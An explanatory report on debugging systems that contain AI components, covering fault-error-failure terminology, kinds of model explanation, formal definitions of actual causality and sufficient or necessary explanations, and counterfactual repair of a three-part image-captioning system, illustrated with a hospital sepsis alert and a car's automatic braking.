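# Explanation in debugging AI components of larger systems

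## Components, faults and the steps of debugging

Debugging means finding out why a system misbehaves and fixing it. In ordinary software, the cause is usually in a few lines of code. In a system that contains an AI model, the cause of a bad output may lie in the model itself or in the data feeds, other programs, settings and people around it. Researchers have proposed using model explanations, which are accounts of why a model gave a particular output, to help find the cause. How much these explanations can help depends on what has gone wrong and how far the debugging has progressed, and engineers had terms for both long before current AI systems existed.

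### A hospital alert and its parts

Suppose a hospital runs an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. A data feed copies temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results from the patient's electronic record. A risk model turns these numbers into a score from 0 to 100. An alarm threshold, set at 25, determines which scores trigger an alert. A nurse receives the alert, examines the patient and calls a doctor if necessary. Hospitals use systems similar to this simplified one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports that hundreds of US hospitals use one such risk model, the Epic Sepsis Model version 2.

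The standard vocabulary for such systems comes from dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a system as a set of interacting components, each of which is itself a system. The subdivision stops at a part whose inner structure nobody can discern or needs to consider. A hospital that buys its risk model may treat it as a single part, while the vendor sees training data, code and settings inside. The definitions also cover the people around the machines, so the nurse is a component too.

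Any of the four parts can hold a fault, the kind of defect that can lead the whole system to fail.

| Component | A possible fault |
|---|---|
| Data feed | The feed has no step to convert Celsius readings, and the model expects Fahrenheit |
| Risk model | The training records list many septic patients as healthy |
| Alarm threshold | Someone typed 52 instead of 25 during an update |
| Nurse | After weeks of false alarms, the nurse closes an alert without examining the patient |

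Data faults of roughly this sort occur in hospitals. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases of alert malfunctions related to how a patient receives a drug. Some alerts appeared when they should not have, and others failed to appear. A common cause was a list of codes that wrongly included routes by which a drug does not reach the whole body.

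In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the wrong threshold is a configuration fault, and the nurse's inaction is also a fault, an omission. Calling the inaction a fault can mislead if the search for the cause ends there. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines *alert fatigue* as the mental state in which alerts have consumed so much time and energy that clinicians override relevant and irrelevant ones alike. A clinician may therefore close an alert because someone set a threshold too low.

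### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues define a *failure* as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

The data feed shows how fault, error and failure connect. For two years every thermometer in the hospital reports Fahrenheit, so the missing conversion step does no harm and the fault is dormant. Then one ward buys thermometers that report Celsius. A patient with a fever of 39.2 °C now has "39.2" in the temperature field, and the model treats the number as Fahrenheit. The fault has become active and has produced an error. The patient's score is 12 instead of the 40 that the correct temperature would have given. The failure is that no alert goes out and nobody examines the patient.

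The bad temperature could easily have caused no failure. A fast heart rate and low blood pressure might have pushed the score above 25 anyway, or a nurse might have felt the patient's forehead. Many errors have no effect outside the system, either because intended or accidental redundancy catches them or because a correct value overwrites the wrong one before anything uses it. A long run without failures is therefore weak evidence that a system has no faults.

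The chain also repeats from component to component. When the feed delivers a wrong temperature, it has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the model. The model then works as built but still produces a wrong score, so an engineer who examines only the model will find a bad output and no defect. Avižienis and colleagues also note that system failures often turn out to have several coexisting faults behind them. In the hospital, one could blame the missing conversion, the purchase of the thermometers, or the absence of any check that would reject a body temperature of 39 °F. Which of these to call *the* cause is partly a question for theories of causation, but in practice it also depends on which one somebody can change.

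### The steps of debugging

Authors divide debugging into different steps. Zeller's teaching slides, *How Failures Come to be*, list seven, while Avižienis and colleagues list three (verify, diagnose, correct) and then repeat the first. This report uses six: notice the failure, reproduce it, locate the component where things went wrong, find the cause, repair it, and check the repair.

The first step in debugging is noticing a problem, which can happen long before anyone knows the cause. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused the alerts from its Epic sepsis model after nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) gives two possible reasons. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, or the alerts may have been accurate but too many for a strained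 hospital, since more than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave went on to intensive care or died. The nurses' complaint is consistent with both, and the remedies differ. An explanation could help at this stage by showing whether the model is relying on something it should not, even where its answers look right. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work on language-processing models, describe this as a main role of explanations, because neither the outputs nor the accuracy figures always reveal such misbehaviour.

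To reproduce the failure, an engineer runs the same patient's data through the system again. This requires a copy of the data from the time of the failure, before anyone corrected the chart. Some faults are hard to reproduce because they become active only under a rare combination of inputs and internal conditions. The engineer wants an explanation to identify which conditions matter, such as whether the low score occurs only for this patient, ward or hour, or whenever the temperature is below 50.

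To locate the component responsible, an engineer works backwards from the failure. *Intro Debugging*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the target as the step that takes in a correct state and produces a wrong one. (The chapter uses "fault" for the wrong state, which Avižienis and colleagues call an "error".) In the hospital, the nurse received no alert, the threshold was 25 as intended, and the score was 12. The engineer then has to find out whether the model received a bad input or mishandled a good one. A breakdown of the score would show that the temperature lowered it, but the engineer would still have to compare the feed with the bedside chart, since a badly trained model could also give a fever too little weight.

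The best-known way to find the cause is the experimental method. *Scientific Debugging*, a textbook chapter by Zeller, works through a small program that should sort the numbers 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11. Zeller first confirms that the zero is in the program's memory and is not a printing error. He then guesses that the sorting routine corrupts the list, which implies that the list is still correct when the routine starts. He drops this guess when he finds that the routine has received three items, 11, 14 and 0. Next he guesses that the wrong length causes the failure. He pauses the program, changes the length from 3 to 2 and lets it continue, and the output is now correct. One more round of testing leads him to the line that passed the wrong length. Zeller calls a hypothesis a *diagnosis* only when it has come through this process, so that it explains the observations so far, including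 the failure, and predicts that the failure will disappear after the fix. By that standard, a plausible explanation involving the temperature field is only a hypothesis until someone corrects the temperature, reruns the model and sees the score rise.

Repair calls for a different kind of answer, an explanation of what else a proposed change would affect. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 10, the missed patient would trigger an alert, but so would many healthy patients, and the Celsius readings would still be wrong. *Intro Debugging* includes fixing the symptom in a list of mock advice from the devil. Checking the repair means testing that the original failure is gone and that the change broke nothing that worked before. An explanation could also help here by showing that the new score is right because the model now receives the right temperature.

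### Why a learned component is harder

Zeller also describes algorithmic debugging, a way to organize the search. A tool starts from a wrong result and prompts the programmer to say whether each intermediate result that fed into it is correct. If a step's inputs are all correct but its output is wrong, the defect is in that step. Zeller reports that the method has not proved effective on real programs, which make millions of function calls. A hospital alert has only four parts, so scale is not a problem, but it is hard to judge whether the risk model's score of 12 was correct for this patient.

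When a system containing a learned model fails, usually nobody can say whether the model is at fault. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, contrast learned models with tax software. A program that computes deductions is right or wrong for any given income, and if the income figure was already wrong, the fault lies with the component that supplied it. A learned model has no specification that defines the right output in this way, and developers often use machine learning because they could not write one. They judge the model by how well it fits a set of examples. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most ordinary software also has only informal or partial specifications. But its engineers can in principle write one down when a dispute arises, and that is often enough to assign blame.

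A learned component also gets its behaviour from data, so that reading the code explains little. Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016), in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, illustrate this with a developer whose classifier should tell vehicles from animals. A faulty script has labelled all five cars in her training data as animals, and the classifier duly calls a new car an animal. Her classifier is a logistic regression, a formula that would also serve as the hospital's risk model:

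score = 100 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Here x is the list of inputs, θ is a list of weights fixed by training, and θ·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. (The factor of 100 only stretches the usual 0-to-1 scale.) Tracing backwards from the output, the developer finds that it depends on every weight, and that every weight depends on every training example. The trace is accurate but does not rule out any possible cause, and the code has no defect.

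According to Zeller's slides, every program failure goes back to some defect, though not every defect causes a failure. A learned component, however, can fail without a defect, because some wrong outputs are expected. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency-department alert with a target of catching 80% of septic patients at a false-positive rate of about 7.2%. If 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, an alert that meets those targets catches 16, misses 4, and wrongly flags about 71 of the other 980. More than four in five alerts are then false, even though the system is performing exactly as planned. In use, the alert caught 76% of septic patients, because the hospital had chosen its threshold to limit alert fatigue among clinicians. Whether that choice was a fault or a sensible compromise is a matter of judgment.

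Newer models also produce many false alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluated version 2 of the Epic model and found that 14.5% of the patients flagged at a threshold of 25 had sepsis. Counted by individual prediction, the model gave roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Performance also varies by site. The 2026 multicentre study covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reported an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. This measure is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

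One missed patient may point to a fault or may be one of the misses that the designers accepted. Researchers also disagree on what a "bug" in a model is. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found the word used for programming mistakes, for especially damaging or inexplicable wrong predictions, and for contamination anywhere in the learning or prediction process that leads to wrong predictions. They adopt the third meaning, which best fits the fault-error-failure chain because it places the fault in something that could be cleaned up rather than in the wrong answer itself. The evidence for such a fault is usually a pattern, such as septic patients from one ward repeatedly scoring low or the miss rate climbing after an update.

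### Four kinds of model explanation

Explanations can be *local*, about one output, or *global*, about the model's behaviour as a whole. The hospital's engineer would want a local explanation for the patient with a score of 12 and might want a global one before switching the alert on. Four kinds of explanation recur in the research on debugging, and they differ in what they point to. Whether any of them finds faults reliably has to be tested by experiment.

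**Feature attributions** give each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. In a logistic regression, the score for the patient's temperature is its difference from a typical temperature, multiplied by the temperature's weight. Scores can't be read directly from larger models in this way, so many methods alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. LIME, a widely used method, gives a relevance score to every word of a text that a model has classified. Such scores can expose a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but does not hold in use. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a collection of newsgroup posts in which certain punctuation marks are more common in one topic because of how its contributors write, and models trained on it use the punctuation to predict the topic.

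**Influential training examples** are training records that, had they been different, would have changed the output being debugged. One way to look for them is to change a record's label, retrain the model and check whether the output changes. Chakarov and colleagues explain that this fails when mistakes come in groups. Correcting one of five mislabelled cars changes nothing, just as no single voter decides an election that ends 56 to 45, although every vote for the winner contributes. They instead consider many alternative labellings of the training set and estimate how often, across all of them, changing one particular record's label would change the output. Records with high scores are the ones to inspect first. For the hospital, these might be old sepsis cases that someone had recorded as healthy.

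**Analysis of a model's internals** is the study of what happens between input and output. A neural network passes its input through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. A researcher can test whether some activations track a property, such as which ward a patient is in, and can then overwrite them and run the rest of the network again. Overwriting matters because a network may carry information that has no effect on its output. If the output changes when the researcher changes only the ward signal, the model uses the ward, which may or may not be a defect.

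**A model's own account of its reasons** is available only from models that produce text. Suppose the hospital replaced its formula with a language model that reads the nursing notes and writes, "Low risk: temperature normal, patient comfortable." The model may give its reasons on request after it answers, or beforehand in a *chain of thought*, the text in which a language model reasons before it acts or answers. These reasons are easy to obtain and read, but they are also an output of the model, so a fault that distorts the score can distort them too. An account can be fluent and still have very little *faithfulness*, researchers' term for the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output.

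## What it means to explain a failure

A car with automatic braking drives into a grey trailer parked across the road. A model uses each image from the car's camera to estimate the chance that something blocks the way, and the car brakes when the estimate is above 50%. For the image of the trailer, the estimate was 30%. An engineer runs a feature attribution and learns that an overexposed patch, where the trailer meets the bright sky, lowered the estimate. She restores the contrast in that patch, and the estimate rises to 80%.

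The engineer now has a correct model explanation but not yet a *failure explanation*, an account of what caused the whole system to fail. A software update may have set the camera's exposure too long, so that the model received an overexposed image. The training data may have contained too few pale trailers against bright skies. Or the camera model's miss may have been within the error rate its designers accepted, while a laser sensor detected the trailer and the braking software wrongly discarded the detection. The attribution is true in all three cases, but each needs a different repair.

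An engineer can also explain a failure without explaining the model. If she restores the old exposure setting, repeats the drive on a test track and sees the car stop, she knows what to repair, even if she doesn't know how the model recognizes a trailer.

### Why this and not that

"Why did the car crash?" has too many true answers. The trailer was in the road, the car was moving, and the score was low. Many philosophers narrow the question to "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the contrast case, or foil. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that a good answer cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller's example is a classifier that correctly labels a picture as a crow. The bird's beak and feathers help explain why the classifier chose "crow", but not why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie",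 because magpies have them too.

The choice of contrast affects which fault an engineer finds. Suppose the car stopped for the same trailer on Monday, in the same light, and hit it on Tuesday. A software update on Monday night could explain the difference, but the shortage of trailers in the training data could not, because it was the same on both days. If instead the contrast is with a car of another make that stopped for the trailer a minute earlier, the position of the sun can't explain the difference, and the engineer should compare the two cars' sensors and braking rules.

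In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, Miller separates questions that compare an event with an imagined foil, or alternative ("Why did the car crash rather than stop?"), from those that compare two real events, such as Monday's drive and Tuesday's. Comparing real events is convenient in debugging because the engineer can read both logs. It works best when the two runs are nearly alike. Miller reports that Lipton required the fact and the foil to have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out.

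Temple, another philosopher, objected that "Why P rather than Q?" is just an ordinary question about why P happened and Q did not. Lipton replied that answering that would mean explaining both halves in full, which is more than the questioner wants. But people sometimes do want a fuller explanation. The survey also describes the view that a plain "why" question has no hidden foil and calls for an unbroken causal chain, which is close to what an accident investigator needs when accounting for every step before a crash.

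### Testing a difference by intervention

A difference between two runs may be a coincidence. The usual test is to change it and see what happens, as Zeller did when he paused his sorting program and corrected the length of the list. Philosophers have built a theory of causation on this idea. In James Woodward's version, called interventionism, X causes Y, roughly, if some possible intervention on X would change Y.

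An intervention on X has to be "surgical", meaning that any change in Y must come about through the change in X and by no other route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms because both depend on air pressure. If someone moves the needle to random positions, the correlation disappears. If they check the air pressure first and set the needle to match, the correlation remains, even though the needle doesn't cause storms. Giving patients a drug can also mislead, because they may recover through the placebo effect even if the drug is useless.

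Repairs often fail this requirement. Suppose a mechanic replaces the camera, which involves restarting the car's computer, and the car now stops for the trailer. The restart may have cleared a stuck process that was the real fault. To find out which change fixed the problem, the mechanic can put the old camera back, restart the computer and repeat the test.

Critics have called such theories circular, because manipulating something means causing it to change. Interventionists accept that they have not reduced causation to anything simpler, but argue that their account still clarifies what causal claims mean. Critics also object that these theories tie causation to what people can do, even though the moon caused tides long before there were people. Interventionists reply that an intervention is any change with the right causal properties, whether or not a person makes it. An engineer can therefore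 accept that the angle of the sun helped cause the crash, even though she cannot change it.

### Causes of a particular event

Experiments like these can establish that overexposure makes the model miss trailers. This general claim does not settle what happened on Tuesday, when the exposure may have been fine. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls general claims *type causality* and claims about particular events *actual causality*. One of his examples of actual causality is the claim that a car's faulty brakes, not the rain or the driver's drunkenness, caused an accident.

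The simplest test of actual causality is the but-for test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test is unreliable when there is a backup cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, but her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would have shattered it anyway.

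Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 to handle such cases, and Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. It starts with a model M, which lists variables and the equations that link them, and a context u, which fixes the background facts. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that situation, ¬ means "not", and [X ← x′] means that someone sets X to x′ from outside. X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

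- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the effect both happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and another value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If X had been different, and the variables in W had stayed as they actually were, the effect would not have happened.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2. This excludes irrelevant additions, such as a sneeze at the moment someone drops a lit cigarette.

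When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. In the bottle example, Halpern includes variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit, so Halpern can put that variable in W and hold it fixed. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if he doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whichever other variables are held at their actual values.

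Contrastive questions also fit this framework. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) presents Miller's formal definition, in which a contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same variable. In the car, the pair might be an exposure of 8 milliseconds rather than 2.

Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition of causality is the right one, and that the most he can do is show that it is useful. In debugging, a definition is useful if it leads to a repair.

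### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

An engineer may want to reproduce a failure, study it, or prevent it. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) give each purpose its own kind of explanation. They study simulated cars that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. They treat the network as a black box and learn about it only by running the simulation with some obstacles removed.

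The model M of a crash has one variable for each obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if absent. Another variable, O, is 1 if the run ends in the same failure as the original crash. The context u₁ is the original scene, and u₀ is the empty track.

- A **sufficient explanation** is a minimal set of obstacles S for which (M, u₀) ⊨ [S ← 1] (O = 1). Put these obstacles on an empty track, and the same crash happens.
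- A **necessary explanation** is a minimal set of obstacles N for which (M, u₁) ⊨ [N ← 0] (O = 0). Take these obstacles out of the original scene, and that crash no longer happens.

"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do. A crash can have several explanations of either kind. In one of Yaacov and colleagues' examples, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. If only obstacle 3 is removed, the crash still happens because 1, 5 and 6 remain, but removing 1 and 3 together prevents it. Obstacles 1 and 3 are therefore a necessary explanation, even though they would not reproduce the crash on their own.

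Sufficient explanations can include far fewer obstacles than the scene contains. The earlier paper, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), introduced them for such systems and examined eight crashes with 15 obstacles each. The median explanation had three obstacles. Finding these explanations takes many simulations, because 15 obstacles have 32,768 possible subsets. Both papers save effort by first trying random removals and ranking obstacles by *degree of responsibility*. An obstacle's degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or 0 if there is none.

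Yaacov and colleagues tested whether necessary explanations help to avoid failures by giving methods a crash and having them search for a similar scene without one. Their own method used a third of its simulation runs to look for necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it with random search and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from passing and failing runs where to look for a passing scene. The tests covered two driving simulators, 15 track configurations and scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles.

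In the simpler simulator, with 400 runs per crash, the new method and random search always succeeded, while DeCaF sometimes failed. The new method's scenes were usually closer to the original. On a short, narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, the average distance was 0.42, against 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. In the more demanding simulator, the new method also succeeded more often. On a straight road with 19 obstacles and only 100 runs, it succeeded in 70% of cases, compared with 30% for random search and 25% for DeCaF. Each percentage comes from only 20 crashes, but the new method had the highest success rate in every setting of that simulator. It took about as long as random search and less time than DeCaF.

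These results concern obstacles in a simulated scene, not faults inside the car. The definitions carry over to components if each variable records whether a component erred. "Removing" an error then means replacing the component's wrong output with the correct one, which requires knowing the correct output.

### Two sensors and one obstacle

Suppose a car with a camera and a laser sensor crashes into a trailer that both sensors missed. If either sensor could have triggered the brake on its own, the crash required both misses. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, either miss was enough to cause the crash.

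| Braking rule | Sufficient explanation | Necessary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Either detection triggers the brake | Both misses together | The camera's miss; also the laser's miss |
| Both sensors must agree | The camera's miss; also the laser's miss | Both misses together |

If the car brakes when either sensor detects the trailer, an engineer who starts with two working sensors has to introduce both misses to reproduce the crash. Introducing only the camera's miss isn't enough, because the laser still detects the trailer and the car brakes. If she starts from the actual crash, she can prevent it by correcting either miss. When the car brakes only if both sensors detect the trailer, she can reproduce the crash by introducing one miss, but she has to correct both to prevent the actual crash.

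The two crashes may look identical in the sensors' logs, and any explanation of the camera model would be the same for both. The crashes differ in the braking rule, which is outside both sensors. If the rule requires both sensors to agree, an engineer who corrects the camera's miss and sees the car crash again would be wrong to conclude that the camera was working properly. Chakarov and colleagues' example of five mislabelled cars is similar, since correcting one label changed nothing.

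The actual causes under Halpern's definition are the same sets as the necessary explanations. Under the either-sensor rule, each miss is an actual cause and has a degree of responsibility of 1. Under the agreement rule, only the two misses together are a cause, and each miss is part of it, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

These numbers describe one crash and do not show how dangerous a miss usually is. Pearl's *probability of sufficiency*, which Chakarov and colleagues use to score training labels, can show this. For the car, it is the probability that a camera miss would have led to a crash, among cases in which the camera detected an obstacle and the car did not crash. If the laser misses 2% of the obstacles that the camera detects, the probability of sufficiency is 0.02 when either sensor can trigger the brake and 1 when both must agree.

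### A fault behind another fault

Now suppose the car has only the camera. A loose cable stops the image from reaching the model. The model also has a training fault and would have missed the trailer even if the image had arrived. Repairing only the cable or only retraining the model would lead to another crash. The necessary explanation therefore contains both faults, while each fault is a sufficient explanation by itself.

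Actual causality can give a different answer, because the loose cable preempted the training fault, as Suzy's rock preempted Billy's. The model never received the image, so it never misread it. If the engineer's causal model includes a variable for "the model received the image and missed the trailer", she can hold that variable at its actual value, false, and find that the car would stop if the cable were repaired. The loose cable is therefore an actual cause, and the training fault is not part of one. Without that variable, the two faults together are the cause, as in the crash where both sensors had to agree.

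Both answers are useful. An investigator reporting what happened on Tuesday should name the cable, since the training fault played no part. But a mechanic also needs to know about the training fault, because the car will hit the next trailer if only the cable is repaired.

The definition of a necessary explanation has another weakness, because it requires only that the system no longer fails *in the same way*. Elimelech and colleagues show a run in which removing one obstacle makes the car crash at a different place, which they count as a different failure. Under the later definition, that obstacle would be a necessary explanation, although the car still crashes without it. The loose cable raises the same problem if the engineer records "no image" and "image misread" as different types of failure. Repairing the cable then changes the type of failure, so the cable alone becomes a necessary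 explanation.

It helps to separate types of failure, because if every crash counted as the same outcome, a search for the cause of one crash could return the cause of another. But the types can't be so narrow that every difference in the car's path counts as a new outcome, because then the smallest change would produce one and no explanation would exist. Elimelech and colleagues leave the grouping to the user and suggest sorting crashes by the obstacle the car hits. When testing a repair, it is safer to check whether the car completes its task.

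### What makes one cause "the" cause

A but-for test also picks out conditions that nobody would call the cause of a crash, such as the fuel in the car's tank. The philosopher Germund Hesslow, whom Miller discusses, used the example of a barn that burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, but people name the cigarette because other barns contain oxygen and do not burn. On Hesslow's account, a cause explains the fire if this barn would not have burned without it and the other barns would have burned with it.

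The cause we identify depends on what we compare the failure with. The cause of the crash may be the exposure setting if we compare it with the same car's earlier drives, or the rule that both sensors must agree if we compare it with cars of another make. Halpern (2008) reached a related conclusion about the formal definition of a cause in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*. He added a theory of what is normal because equations alone did not match people's judgments about causes.

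"Normal" can mean usual or required, and the two can conflict. After weeks of false alarms, the nurses in the sepsis example may usually close alerts without examining the patient, although the hospital's rules forbid it. If a nurse then misses a patient, an investigator who goes by the rules will single out the nurse's inaction as the cause, while one who goes by what nurses usually do will look instead at whatever produces so many false alarms.

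People also tend to name a cause that they can change. The experiments with simulated cars were designed to reflect this. Yaacov and colleagues did not allow their method to remove the obstacle that the car had hit, partly because that answer would be uninteresting and partly to represent things that nobody can repair. Elimelech and colleagues kept the shape of the track fixed, so the track, including any sharp bends, never appeared in an explanation.

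Suppose we can also change the braking rule in the two-sensor car, which requires both sensors to detect an obstacle. Letting either sensor trigger braking would not have prevented this crash, because both missed the trailer. Switching the rule and correcting one miss would have prevented it, and so would correcting both misses. Since either miss could be the one corrected, there are now three necessary explanations, each with two parts. A team that controls the camera and the braking software can correct the camera's miss and switch the rule, a repair the sensor suppliers cannot make. It is debatable whether the rule is a fault, since requiring agreement also prevents needless braking.

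Another way to choose is to prefer the smallest change that avoids the failure. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) revises the degree of responsibility to account for how far an obstacle has to move, as well as how many obstacles have to change. However, the user has to supply the measure of distance, and a small change to a number can be a burdensome repair, as lowering the hospital's alarm threshold would be.

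Two people can name different causes for a single failure and both be right. If a model gives a septic patient a risk score of 24 and the alarm goes off only at 25, the hospital could have prevented the failure with a lower threshold, and the vendor could have prevented it with a better-trained model. When an AI agent fails partway through a long task, rival definitions of the decisive step reflect similar choices about which cause to name. Over many failures, engineers can instead measure how often correcting each component would have helped. Some safety researchers doubt that failures in complex systems have a root cause at all.

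## Finding which component to fix

An image-captioning system gave a photograph the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", but the photograph showed no blender. The system has three learned components. A visual detector lists words for what the image seems to contain, each with a score between 0 and 1. A language model, of an older statistical kind with no access to the image, turns those words into the 500 most likely captions. A reranker compares the captions with the image and picks one. In this case, the detector gave "blender" a score of only 0.57, the language model ranked the blender caption 108th, and the reranker moved it to first place.

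In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) used this system to test a way to find which component is most worth improving. In *counterfactual repair*, an engineer replaces a component's output with a correct one, then runs the rest of the system to see whether it now succeeds. This can be done for a single failure, but Nushi and colleagues did it for 1,000 images and measured how much the whole system improved.

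### Repairing a captioning system by hand

A better detector would have taken a lot of engineering, so the researchers paid online workers to stand in for one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Workers rate the captions that the system produces now. A caption counts as satisfactory if a majority of its raters give it 4 or 5 out of 5.
2. Workers correct the output of one component.
3. The researchers put the corrected output back into the system and run the later components on it.
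4. Workers rate the new captions.

To repair several components, the researchers repeat steps 2 and 3 from the first component to the last, because correcting the words changes the captions the language model writes.

There were five repairs. For the detector, workers looked at the image and added or removed objects in one task and activities in another. For the language model, they read captions without the image and marked those that made no sense or were not fluent, and the researchers deleted the marked captions. For the reranker, they saw the image with its ten highest-ranked captions and picked up to three that fitted best. The caption with the most votes became the system's output.

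| Repair | Satisfactory captions | Good captions that stayed good | Bad captions that became good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 83.3% | 47.2% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 95.8% | 9.2% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 94.5% | 45.0% |
| All three | 86.9% | 95.8% | 74.6% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker, but the reranker repair gained 15.8 percentage points and the detector repair 10.2. The reranker repair had an advantage because the reranker comes last, so people chose the same captions that people then rated. It still could not give every image a good caption, because for 19.2% of images most workers found none among the ten.

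### Repairs that did little or did harm

The language-model repair gained only 1.5 points, although it took up to $900 of the $1,850 that Nushi and colleagues spent on the full set of repairs. They explain that most captions with language mistakes had other problems too. The repair was also weak because it could delete bad captions but not write better ones. For one image, the detector's list included "horse" both before and after the repair, yet none of the language model's captions described the unlikely scene. A language model that could describe unlikely scenes might have gained much more than 1.5 points.

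The detector repair improved captions overall but made some worse. About 199 of the 422 bad captions became good, while about 97 of the 578 good ones stopped being good. Some of these losses may be noise, because raters can judge the same caption differently on different days. Others have a likely explanation. For an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer", and the original caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer." After workers corrected the list, "glasses" probably carried more weight. Teddy bears in glasses are rare in captions, so the language model added a person, and the new caption began "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear".

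Correcting activities alone lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That drop of seven captions in 1,000 is too small to prove harm, but better verbs evidently helped this language model little. With the right verb in its list, it sometimes produced phrases like "A woman holding an office". Correcting objects alone raised the share to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting both objects and activities did.

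Whether repairs reinforce each other can depend on the measure of success. The three repairs' separate gains in satisfactory captions add up to 27.5 points, and making all three together gained 29.1. On CIDEr, an automatic score that compares a caption with human-written captions for the same image, the separate gains add up to 0.190, but the joint gain was only 0.132. Repairing the reranker produced the largest separate gain on both measures.

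### Dividing a joint gain

A smaller system makes it easier to see why separate gains need not add up. Suppose a detector tags 80% of images correctly, and a captioner writes a good caption for 90% of correctly tagged images and 10% of wrongly tagged ones. The system succeeds in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. A perfect detector would raise this to 90%. With the original detector, a captioner that never failed on correctly tagged images, but was no better on wrongly tagged ones, would raise it to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82%.

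| | Captioner as it is | Captioner perfect on correct tags |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector as it is** | 74% | 82% |
| **Perfect detector** | 90% | 100% |

The separate gains of 16 and 8 points add up to 24, but the joint gain is 26. In every 100 images, 20 have wrong tags. If only the detector improves, the captioner still fails on 2 of those 20, and these 2 images need both repairs.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, is a standard way to divide such a gain. It considers every order in which one could make the repairs and averages what each repair adds. The detector repair adds 16 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes after the captioner repair (from 82% to 100%), so its share is 17. The captioner repair adds 8 or 10, so its share is 9. The shares sum to 26. For n components, the share of component i is

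φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other components, and v(S) is the success rate after repairing the components in S.

The split measures how much of the distance to a perfect system each component accounts for, without favouring whichever is repaired first. But an engineer who can make only one repair should compare the gains from each repair alone, 16 and 8 points, rather than the shares of 17 and 9. She should also consider how long each repair takes. If the detector takes three months to perfect and the captioner takes one, the detector gains about 5 points a month and the captioner 8. Perfect components are also rare. Halving the detector's errors, so that it is right 90% of the time, would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, a gain of 8 points. The split also doesn't explain any particular bad caption.

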